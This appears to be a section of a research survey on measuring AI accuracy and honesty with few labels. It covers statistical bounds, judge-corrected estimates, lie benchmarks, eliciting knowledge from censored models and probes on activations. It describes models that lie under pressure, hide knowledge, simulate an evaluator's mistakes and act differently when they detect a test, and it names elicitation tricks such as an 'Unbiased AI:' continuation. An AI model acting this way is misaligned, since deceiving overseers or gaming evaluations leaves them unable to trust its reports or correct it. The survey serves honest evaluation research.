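Sometimes an overseer knows how many of the correct answers are yes but not which ones. A hospital might publish how many patients recovered without saying who they were, for example. If a model predicts that 70% of patients will recover and only half do, the arithmetic for the balanced key in the opening section puts its error rate between 20% and 80%. In general, if the model says yes to a share p of questions and the right answer is yes for a share π, its error rate e satisfies

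|p − π| ≤ e ≤ min(p + π, 2 − p − π).

This is an example of what Manski calls Fréchet bounds, after the probability theorist Maurice Fréchet, who in 1951 studied what can be inferred about a joint distribution from two separate distributions. The logician George Boole had suggested the idea a century earlier.

Knowing how many of the right answers are yes is more useful when some of the questions are also labeled. Suppose the model says yes to 700 of 1,000 questions, and the overseer knows that the right answer is yes for 500 of them. People check 200 of the model's answers and find 180 right. Among these 200 questions, the model said yes to 100, and the right answer is yes for 100. On the other 800 questions, the model said yes 600 times and the right answer is yes for 400, so the model is wrong on at least 200 and at most 600. Its overall accuracy is therefore between 0.38 and 0.78, compared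 with 0.18 to 0.98 from the labels alone.

The known total shows that the model got at most 75% of the unchecked questions right, which rules out the estimate of 0.90. It therefore refutes the assumption that the model does equally well on questions nobody can check, which no set of answers could do alone. But a known total doesn't always help this much. If the model had said yes to 400 of the remaining 800 questions, it could have been right about all 800 or none.

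### Labels that settle a direction

Several methods in earlier sections narrow the possibilities to a labeling and its exact opposite. A few random labels are usually enough to choose between them. Suppose a probe's labels are either right on 90% of items or reversed on 90%. The overseer labels five random items and picks the direction that matches at least three. This gives the wrong direction only if at least three of the five come from the unusual 10%, which has a probability of

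10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. With a single label, the risk would be 10%.

The overseer needs many more labels if the probe is less accurate. If the probe is right on only 60% of items, or wrong on 60% because its labels are reversed, an overseer who labels five random items will choose the wrong direction 32% of the time. Reducing that risk below 1% takes about 130 labels.

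Five labels are also too few to confirm that the probe is 90% accurate. A probe that is right on 70% of items will match all five labels 17% of the time. Five matches give an overseer good reason to choose that direction, but much less reason to trust the probe on any particular item.

The five items should come from the questions the overseer cares about. For example, Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did well on scientific statements but worse than guessing on the negations of those statements, so using labels for the original statements to pick a direction would have given the wrong one for the negations. Training a probe on easy questions and using it on hard ones carries the same risk.

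### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that an overseer with only a few labels can rank models in exactly the wrong order by using a strong model's answers as the key for the remaining questions. Suppose the strong model, acting as judge, is 84% accurate on yes/no questions, and the models it grades are right wherever it is right and on some other questions too. A model that is 90% accurate then disagrees with the judge on 6% of questions and scores 94%, while a perfect model disagrees on 16% and scores 84%.

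Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses random labels to correct the judge. The estimate of accuracy is

(share of unlabeled answers the judge accepts) + (share of labeled answers that are right − share of labeled answers the judge accepts).

Suppose people label 200 random answers with these results:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
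|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 164 | 16 |
| Answer is wrong | 6 | 14 |

The judge accepts 85% of the labeled answers, but 90% are right, so its acceptance rate is 5 points too low. If it accepts 84% of another 20,000 answers, the estimated share of right answers is 0.84 + 0.05 = 0.89. This is below 0.90 because the judge accepts a smaller share of the other answers than of the labeled ones, which suggests that the labeled sample was a little better than average. The estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, because the labels measure that bias on this model's own answers, so no error rates have to be borrowed from elsewhere.

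In this example, though, the overseer would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge. With so many unlabeled answers, nearly all the sampling error comes from the correction. The correction's variance is 0.1075 per label, compared with 0.09 for counting right answers. The judge is wrong about 22 of the 200 answers, while the model got only 20 wrong.

The remedy is to average the two estimates, with a weight that depends on how closely the judge's verdicts match the truth. The best weight on the corrected estimate is about 0.43, which gives an accuracy of 0.896 and reduces the margin of error from 0.042 to 0.036. With the judge's 20,000 verdicts, the 200 labels give about the same precision as 270 labels would alone.

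Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can get more out of these data, if it treats the judge as a black box and the labels are a random sample. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, the verdicts multiply the value of the labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²).

They also prove that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers. Even unlimited verdicts can then at best double the value of the labels. A judge like this adds little because it is right no more often than someone who accepts every answer without reading it. If the model is 90% accurate, that person is right 90% of the time.

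Even a very useful judge stays within this limit. Suppose the model is 90% accurate, and the judge rejects every wrong answer and one in nine right answers. Its verdicts are right 90% of the time and reduce the number of labels needed from 200 to about 111. A judge that accepted a random 90% of answers would be right 82% of the time and have no bias on average, but would save no labels.

In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the value of the labels more than doubled only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts never doubled it, though they came close for some models. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts consistently helped, but the gain stayed below a factor of two for models about as good as the judge. These models are now old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model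 it judges.

Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 2/ε, so a judge with half as many errors could reduce the number of labels needed by up to a factor of four. Such a judge is realistic when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. But an overseer evaluating the strongest available model on questions that are as hard to judge as to answer should expect to need at least half as many labels as without the judge.

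Later work has mostly refined the method. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared it with design-based supervised learning on four sets of short texts in English or German. On average, both methods did better than a small number of expert labels alone. Design-based supervised learning did better overall, but its performance varied more between datasets, so it isn't clear which method an overseer should choose for a new task.

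An overseer may also want a separate accuracy for each subject. With 200 labels spread over 20 subjects, each subject gets ten, which gives a margin of error of about 0.19 at 90% accuracy. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) considers how to choose between estimators in this situation. If the overseer tests them against held-out labels from the same sample, even an adjusted score can make an estimator that uses only labels look better than it is, and one that uses no labels look worse by the same amount. The paper proposes a further correction.

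All these methods need labels from a random sample, or at least from one with known selection probabilities. If the 200 labeled answers were the only ones people could check, the correction would measure the judge's bias on checkable answers and apply it to the rest. The overseer would still get an estimate of 0.896 with a margin of 0.036. But without assumptions about the other 20,000 answers, the labels would be compatible with any accuracy from about 1% to 99.9%.

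### Labels that rule out an option

Experts who don't know the right answer may still know that a particular answer is wrong. A cardiologist might be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; ICLR 2026) shows how to estimate accuracy from such labels.

Suppose each question has K options, and for each question someone rules out one of the K − 1 wrong options, chosen at random with equal probability. A model that answers correctly never picks the option that was ruled out. A model that answers wrongly picks it with probability 1/(K − 1). If the model's accuracy is A, the rate r at which it picks the ruled-out option is therefore (1 − A)/(K − 1), and

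A = 1 − (K − 1)r.

With four options, a model that picks the ruled-out option 5% of the time is 85% accurate.

To get such labels, Yin and colleagues propose assigning each answer option to a specialist. For each question, the overseer picks a specialist at random and asks them whether the answer is in their field. A yes identifies the right answer, and a no rules out one option. Since every specialist is equally likely to be asked, each wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out.

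These labels carry less information than ordinary ones. To get the same precision as n ordinary labels, the overseer needs

n × (1 + (K − 2)/A).

If a model answers four-option questions with 90% accuracy, it takes about 644 labels that each name one randomly chosen wrong option to estimate that accuracy as precisely as 200 ordinary labels would. With ten options and 78% accuracy, each ordinary label provides as much precision as about 11 of these labels.

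Yin and colleagues tested the method on benchmarks with known answers, using OpenAI's GPT-5-nano for the first three rows below and GPT-4.1-nano for the last. Each estimate is an average over three runs, with the typical standard deviation of a single run in brackets. The first two methods used 300 labels each, or 120 for GPQA. The estimates in the last column combine the ordinary labels with K − 1 times as many labels that rule out an option.

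| Benchmark (number of options) | Full answer key | Ordinary labels | Ruled-out options | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (10) | 78.0% | 78.3% (2.4) | 77.0% (8.0) | 78.0% (1.8) |
| MedQA (4) | 92.7% | 92.9% (1.5) | 92.7% (2.7) | 91.9% (1.1) |
| GPQA (4) | 59.5% | 64.2% (4.4) | 59.2% (9.4) | 65.1% (3.3) |
| MATH (5) | 44.2% | 47.6% (2.9) | 48.4% (7.7) | 44.9% (2.4) |

Adding the weaker labels made the estimates steadier on all four benchmarks. The weaker labels alone can give very imprecise estimates when there are many options. On a set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, they gave an estimated accuracy of 11% with a standard deviation of 16 points, while ordinary labels gave 19% with a standard deviation of 7 points.

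Yin and colleagues also used these labels to guide two programs that search for better ways to organize a model's work. The resulting systems did better than hand-designed ones on science questions, mathematics and medical abstracts. For each program, the researchers tried both the raw rate of avoiding ruled-out options and the corrected accuracy, and reported whichever did better, which somewhat inflates the results.

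No specialists took part in these experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the labels from the answer keys. The results therefore confirm the statistics, but they don't show how often real specialists would be wrong or unsure, or how much trouble overlapping fields would cause.

The estimate can also be badly wrong, however many labels are collected, if the ruled-out option isn't chosen at random from the wrong ones. For example, a model might be 70% accurate on questions with four options and always pick the most tempting wrong option when it errs. If annotators rule out that option, the model picks it 30% of the time, and the formula gives an accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.3 = 10%. If they rule out the most obviously wrong option, the model never picks it, and the formula gives 100%.

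Without the assumption of a random draw, we still know that the model is wrong whenever it picks a ruled-out option, so its accuracy is between 0 and 1 − r. If r is 0.1, accuracy is at most 90%, whereas with the assumption we could conclude that it is 70%.

An overseer who is evaluating only one model can ask the specialist whose field covers the model's answer, instead of picking a specialist at random. If the model answers heart disease, the cardiologist's yes or no shows whether that answer is right, so 200 questions chosen at random give 200 ordinary labels for that model. But if the overseer picks specialists at random, they can reuse the verdicts for other models, and the choice of specialist doesn't reveal the model's answer.

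## Measuring belief and predicting honesty beyond the tests

Even with a label for every answer, the overseer could not tell whether the model was honest, because honesty depends on the model's beliefs, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers instead compare the model's answers with a stand-in, something they can observe and expect to match those beliefs.

| Stand-in for belief | What the overseer has to assume |
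|---|---|
| The model's answer when nothing pushes it to lie | Neutral answers are honest, and pressure changes what the model says without changing what it believes |
| A fact that researchers trained the model to conceal | The model still believes the fact |
| What a censored model says when someone gets around the censorship | The model thinks this account is true and doesn't just know that other people give it |
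| The output of a probe trained on the model's activations | The probe detects belief, on new questions as well as on its training examples |

### How much a wrong stand-in matters

Suppose the model's answers contradict the stand-in on a share m of questions, and the stand-in differs from the real belief on at most a share e. Let d be the share of answers that contradict the real belief. An answer that contradicts the belief also contradicts the stand-in, unless the stand-in is wrong on that question, so d is at most m + e. By the same argument with belief and stand-in swapped, m is at most d + e. Together these give

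max(0, m − e) ≤ d ≤ min(1, m + e).

If 30 of 100 answers contradict the stand-in, and the stand-in is wrong on at most 10 questions, then between 20 and 40 answers were dishonest. The number is 20 if all 10 errors fall on answers that contradicted the stand-in but matched the belief, and 40 if they all fall on answers that matched the stand-in but contradicted the belief. Both cases fit the data, so the range can't be narrowed without more information.

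If the model was honest throughout, e must be at least as large as m. So the overseer can also use m as the minimum error in the stand-in needed to explain all the apparent dishonesty.

Asking more questions gives a better estimate of m but no information about e. Comparing two stand-ins can show that one is bad, but their agreement doesn't show that either is good, just as two models can agree and both be wrong.

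### Neutral answers and answers under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses neutral answers as the stand-in for belief. Each of its 1,500 test cases combines a factual proposition, such as "the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%", with a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. The researchers give the model this prompt once, ask about the proposition neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the proposition has a yes-or-no answer.

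If the model's neutral answers are consistent, the researchers treat them as its belief and count an answer under pressure that contradicts them as a lie. They don't count evasive replies as lies, or cases where the neutral answers conflict. Some prompts supply the relevant fact, and the researchers then assume the model believes it.

Among ten well-known models of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of cases, and Grok 2 most often, in 63%. The bound applies only to cases with a clear answer and a clear belief. None of the models whose results Ren and colleagues break down was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted its neutral answers in at least 26.6/(26.6 + 46), or about 37%, of the clear cases. If it was honest in all the clear cases, its neutral answers must have misrepresented its beliefs in at least 37% of them.

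The paper reports two agreement rates, but neither measures e. People who labeled 150 cases by hand agreed with the automated verdicts 86.4% of the time, which shows how well the automated system classifies answers. When the researchers asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, its replies agreed with the system's verdicts in 83.6% of clear cases. This compares some of the model's statements with others, and all of them could misrepresent its beliefs.

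The biggest worry is that pressure changes the model's belief. Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that claim to offer new evidence, but many of the remaining prompts give the model a role to play. In one, the model speaks for a drug company that has recalled a painkiller because of possible contamination, and a manager wants to focus on a packaging defect. One model told a customer that a packaging defect had triggered the recall. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) used this case in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* and suggest that a model may hold different beliefs while it plays such a role. They also had GPT-5 review their labels of which responses were lies, and about a quarter of the labels changed.

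Neutral answers can also hide dishonesty. A model that tells the same lie with and without pressure never contradicts itself, so it gets a perfect score.

Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Across 27 models, the rank correlation with training compute was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for the honesty score. The honesty correlation may exaggerate the problem, because larger models gave consistent neutral answers more often, so more of their answers could count as lies.

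Newer models score much better. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the 500 cases that Ren and colleagues kept private, Claude Sonnet 4 avoided lying in 95% of cases with thinking on. But the score counts evasions and missing beliefs as not lying, and these make up roughly 25–35% of cases. If Claude Sonnet 4 had a similar share, it contradicted its neutral answers in 6–7% of the clear cases. With e = 0.1, between 0% and about 17% of its answers in the clear cases were dishonest. For a model with so few contradictions, the conclusion depends more on the stand-in's errors than on the test result.

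### Concealed and censored knowledge

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training a model to conceal a particular fact. They then know what the model is hiding and can test whether a method reveals it. But artificial concealment may be unusually easy to detect, or may work differently from dishonesty that arises in ordinary training.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies a more natural example, models that Chinese developers train to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. These models often make false claims or refuse to answer, but they sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they have the information.

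The researchers chose 90 questions on which Qwen3-32B did badly. They collected over 1,500 relevant facts from the answers of an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, and had another model check the facts. They asked each censored model every question ten times and counted a fact as recovered if the answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it.

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking revealed 26% of the facts about the censored topics, and 73% after the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of honesty about other subjects. Those examples didn't mention the censored topics, so they can't have taught the model these facts. At least 47% of the facts came out only after fine-tuning.

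This is strong evidence that the model had been holding back information, but 47% is not a rate of dishonesty. Leaving out a fact is different from denying it, and Friedl and colleagues' definition covers only the answers a model gives. The evidence is also one-sided, because the model may not know the remaining 27% of the facts, or the fine-tuning may have failed to bring them out.

The model also may not believe what it reveals. One of the most effective techniques was to write a transcript in which a "Chinese AI" gives the official line, and let the model continue after the label "Unbiased AI:". A model that knows both accounts could write either speaker's part without considering either account more likely to be true. The fine-tuning result is harder to explain this way, because it didn't depend on a prompt with two opposing speakers.

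Some techniques seem to work by disrupting censorship rather than encouraging honesty. Filling the prompt with 16 truthful answers to other questions helped a lot, but so did filling it with ordinary chat. The results also support the worry about artificial concealment. Having the model write part of the user's message revealed secrets in earlier experiments, mostly on models trained to hide them, but it made both Qwen models' answers less honest.

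### Training for honesty

Rewarding a model for correct answers on questions people can check may not make it honest. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. A human engineer gives a verdict on each program, and the agent earns a reward when its answer matches. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, an agent that honestly reports its best guess behaves exactly like one that predicts the engineer's verdict, and both earn the full reward.

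Both agents then get 1,000 new programs, 50 of which contain a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. If both notice all the bugs, the honest agent reports them, while the other calls those 50 programs correct because the engineer would. If the engineer checks their answers, the honest agent appears to have made 50 mistakes and the dishonest one none.

Friedl and colleagues call the second agent an evaluation simulator. Their Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make learnable mistakes during training, meaning that the agent can predict when the evaluator will probably be wrong. Suppose the engineer overlooks a certain kind of bug 80% of the time. An agent that recognizes this bug earns the reward 80% of the time if it calls the code correct, and 20% of the time if it tells the truth. To get the highest possible reward, the agent must therefore say something it doesn't believe. Unpredictable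 mistakes are less harmful. If the engineer gives the wrong verdict on a random 10% of programs, an agent that knows the right answer still does best by reporting it.

The theorem applies to agents that find the best policy under every change to their environment, which no real model does. Such an agent may also lie only rarely, since the truth and the predicted verdict may differ on only a few questions. But the theorem shows that a more capable agent can be less honest when the feedback has predictable flaws.

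Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who, like the engineer in the first example, makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If training is indifferent between agents that do equally well, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. "Indifferent" means that, for all the developers know, training could produce either one.

With this definition, the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. The theorem shows that a dishonest agent is possible, but not how likely it is. Training might favor honesty if reporting the truth is simpler than modeling the engineer's mistakes. It might favor simulation if the model has already learned from its training text to predict what people say. The theorem would no longer apply to a developer who could show that training reliably favors honest agents. The experiment on Qwen is mildly encouraging because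 honesty training in some subjects partly carried over to others.

### Behavior that depends on the test

Testing has a similar limitation. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers an evaluator who sees a model's behavior in a finite set of situations, where the model may respond to clues that it is in a test. If two possible models behave identically in all the tested situations but differently in others, the evaluator can't tell which one is being tested.

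This is true even if neither model can recognize a test, because it follows mainly from the assumption that they behave identically in the tested situations. If test questions are a random sample of the questions a model gets in use, and the model can't tell which ones are tests, its honesty in the test is a fair guide to its honesty in use. Clues that a question is a test undermine this inference because they allow the model to treat the sample differently.

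Santos-Grueiro also gives an upper bound on how much a model's behavior can differ between tests and real use. Let I be the mutual information between the model's input and whether it is in a test, calculated with natural logarithms and assuming tests and real use are equally common. The probability of any response can differ between the two settings by at most √(2I). If the model's only clue to the setting is right 55% of the time, I is about 0.005 and the bound is 10 percentage points.

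We can derive a similar limit for honesty without calculating I. Suppose a model's dishonesty rate is 30 points higher in real use than in tests. Someone who knew its beliefs and guessed "test" when it answered honestly and "real use" when it didn't would be right 65% of the time. In general, if nobody with the model's information could guess correctly more than a fraction q of the time, the dishonesty rates differ by at most 2q − 1. The limit is 10 points for q = 0.55 and 80 points for q = 0.9.

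Suppose an overseer finds that a model suspects a test in 96% of test cases. To interpret this figure, we also need to know how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If that rate is also 96%, the suspicion can't explain a difference in average behavior between tests and ordinary use. If it is 10%, a model that was honest only when it suspected a test would be dishonest in 4% of tests and 90% of ordinary conversations. We also couldn't tell from the 96% figure whether the model acts on its suspicion.

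A model doesn't need to be very capable to behave this way. Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning to make Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, comply when a prompt openly signaled an evaluation and behave differently when the signal was only implicit.

Test results can also be a poor guide to ordinary use because they can depend on how the instructions are worded. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, Bronder (2026) had a model play a text adventure and declare how its quest had ended. The model made false declarations in 18 of 59 games, and in none of 58 games when Bronder added a sentence explaining how to win. This was one model in one game, but an overseer who had tried only one version of the instructions would have been badly misled.

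### Does seeing more than text help?

Mason and Anand (2026) argue in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that nobody can verify a model's honesty from its text alone. They define honesty as answering questions that have a knowable answer and declining to answer the rest. This differs from saying what one believes, since a model that gives a false answer it believes would fail their test.

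Their first theorem uses the example of someone asking about Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study of mitochondrial decay. The study exists in one possible world, where the model should describe it, but not in another, where the model should decline to answer. If the model sees only the question and behaves the same way in both worlds, it can't do the right thing more than half the time in both. The theorem is correct but proves less than it seems to, because a real model's training data would probably differ between the two worlds, and so might its answer. It also limits what a model can know, not what an overseer can verify.

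The second theorem is closer to the overseer's problem. If checking an answer takes more resources than the overseer has, a true answer and a plausible invention get the same reward, so that reward can't teach the model to tell them apart. As with Theorem 5.2, this shows that the feedback doesn't guarantee honest behavior. Mason and Anand go further and conclude that no learning algorithm can produce honest behavior in such cases. That is too strong, because a model could learn from questions the overseer can check and apply what it learned to others.

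As a remedy, they propose giving overseers the probabilities from which a model chooses each token (a word or part of a word). The overseer can use these to calculate the entropy, which is high when the model has many plausible ways to continue. They tested this on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions. Without any checking, the models handled 75.8% of the questions correctly. Checking 30% of the answers, chosen by entropy, raised this to 90.2%, and choosing the longest answers instead raised it to 87.6%.

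Entropy scored 0.757 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The models' stated confidence scored only 0.28–0.36, because they tended to be more confident when they were making things up. Scores this far below 0.5 are still informative, because an overseer who trusted the least confident answers most would have scored 0.64–0.72 using only text. The overseer would have needed a few labels to discover that higher confidence tended to accompany made-up answers.

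An overseer who could run the same prompt without limit could also work out the token probabilities from the text, because they describe how often the model would produce each token. Having them directly saves a lot of effort, but it doesn't narrow the identified set for honesty beyond what unlimited sampling would.

A model that lies fluently could give every word of the lie a high probability. Mason and Anand similarly found that invented citations had lower entropy than real ones. They argue that standard training can't change entropy separately from correctness, but leave open whether deliberate training could. Instruction-tuning damages calibration, which is a reason to doubt their claim about standard training.

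### What activations can add

An honest agent and an evaluation simulator could have different activations even if they gave the same answer to every question. An overseer who knew which features of the activations represented belief could therefore distinguish models that no behavioral test can tell apart.

Casademunt and colleagues used probes to try to detect false answers from the censored models. They trained the probes on 306 pairs of examples in which the model gave the same response after being told to be accurate and after being told to be inaccurate. In the example they print, the model correctly calls the blue whale the largest mammal both times. The probes may therefore have learned to recognize an instruction to deceive rather than a false statement. Still, they worked fairly well on censored answers, which were given without such an instruction, so they seem to have detected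 something more general.

For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the probes did about as well as asking the model to check its own answer as if another model had written it. For Qwen3-32B, they did worse. This self-check was nearly as accurate as having GPT-4.1-mini check the answers. Such checks are useful for catching falsehoods, but GPT-4.1-mini could recognize the false answers because it knew the facts, not because it had access to the Qwen models' beliefs. An overseer can't count on having that knowledge when a model knows more than anyone available to check it.

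Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labeled examples from 12 settings and used some of them to fine-tune language models, rather than train probes, to detect the models' own lies. On kinds of lies that were in the training data, the detectors' score rose from 0.60 to 0.95, on the same scale as before. On new kinds it stayed at 0.70–0.75, barely better than prompting without training. This suggests that the detectors learned superficial features of each setting. For instance, training on one kind of pretended inability helped with another, but training on factual lies didn't help with role play. Simply prompting a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, gave scores of 0.98–0.99. All these scores measure agreement with the researchers' labels, which depend on the same uncertain judgments about belief as MASK's do.

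An overseer could try to estimate a probe's error rate, e, on easy questions. If the model almost certainly knows the answers, the correct labels can stand in for its beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were right about 82% of the time on simple scientific statements, so on this assumption e is about 0.18. If a model contradicted such a probe on 25% of questions, between 7% and 43% of its answers would be dishonest. On negated versions of the statements, the probes were right only about 39% of the time. With e = 0.61, the range becomes 0% to 86%. Since the error rate changed this much between two sets of easy statements, the overseer has even less reason to assume that it carries over to questions nobody can answer.

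Current interpretability tools can therefore help an overseer decide which answers to investigate, but they don't yet provide a stand-in with a known error rate. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to give feedback during training, which might favor honest agents in a way that feedback on behavior alone can't. But a model could learn to satisfy the probe without becoming honest. To check whether this had happened, the overseer would need a second measure of belief that wasn't used in training.
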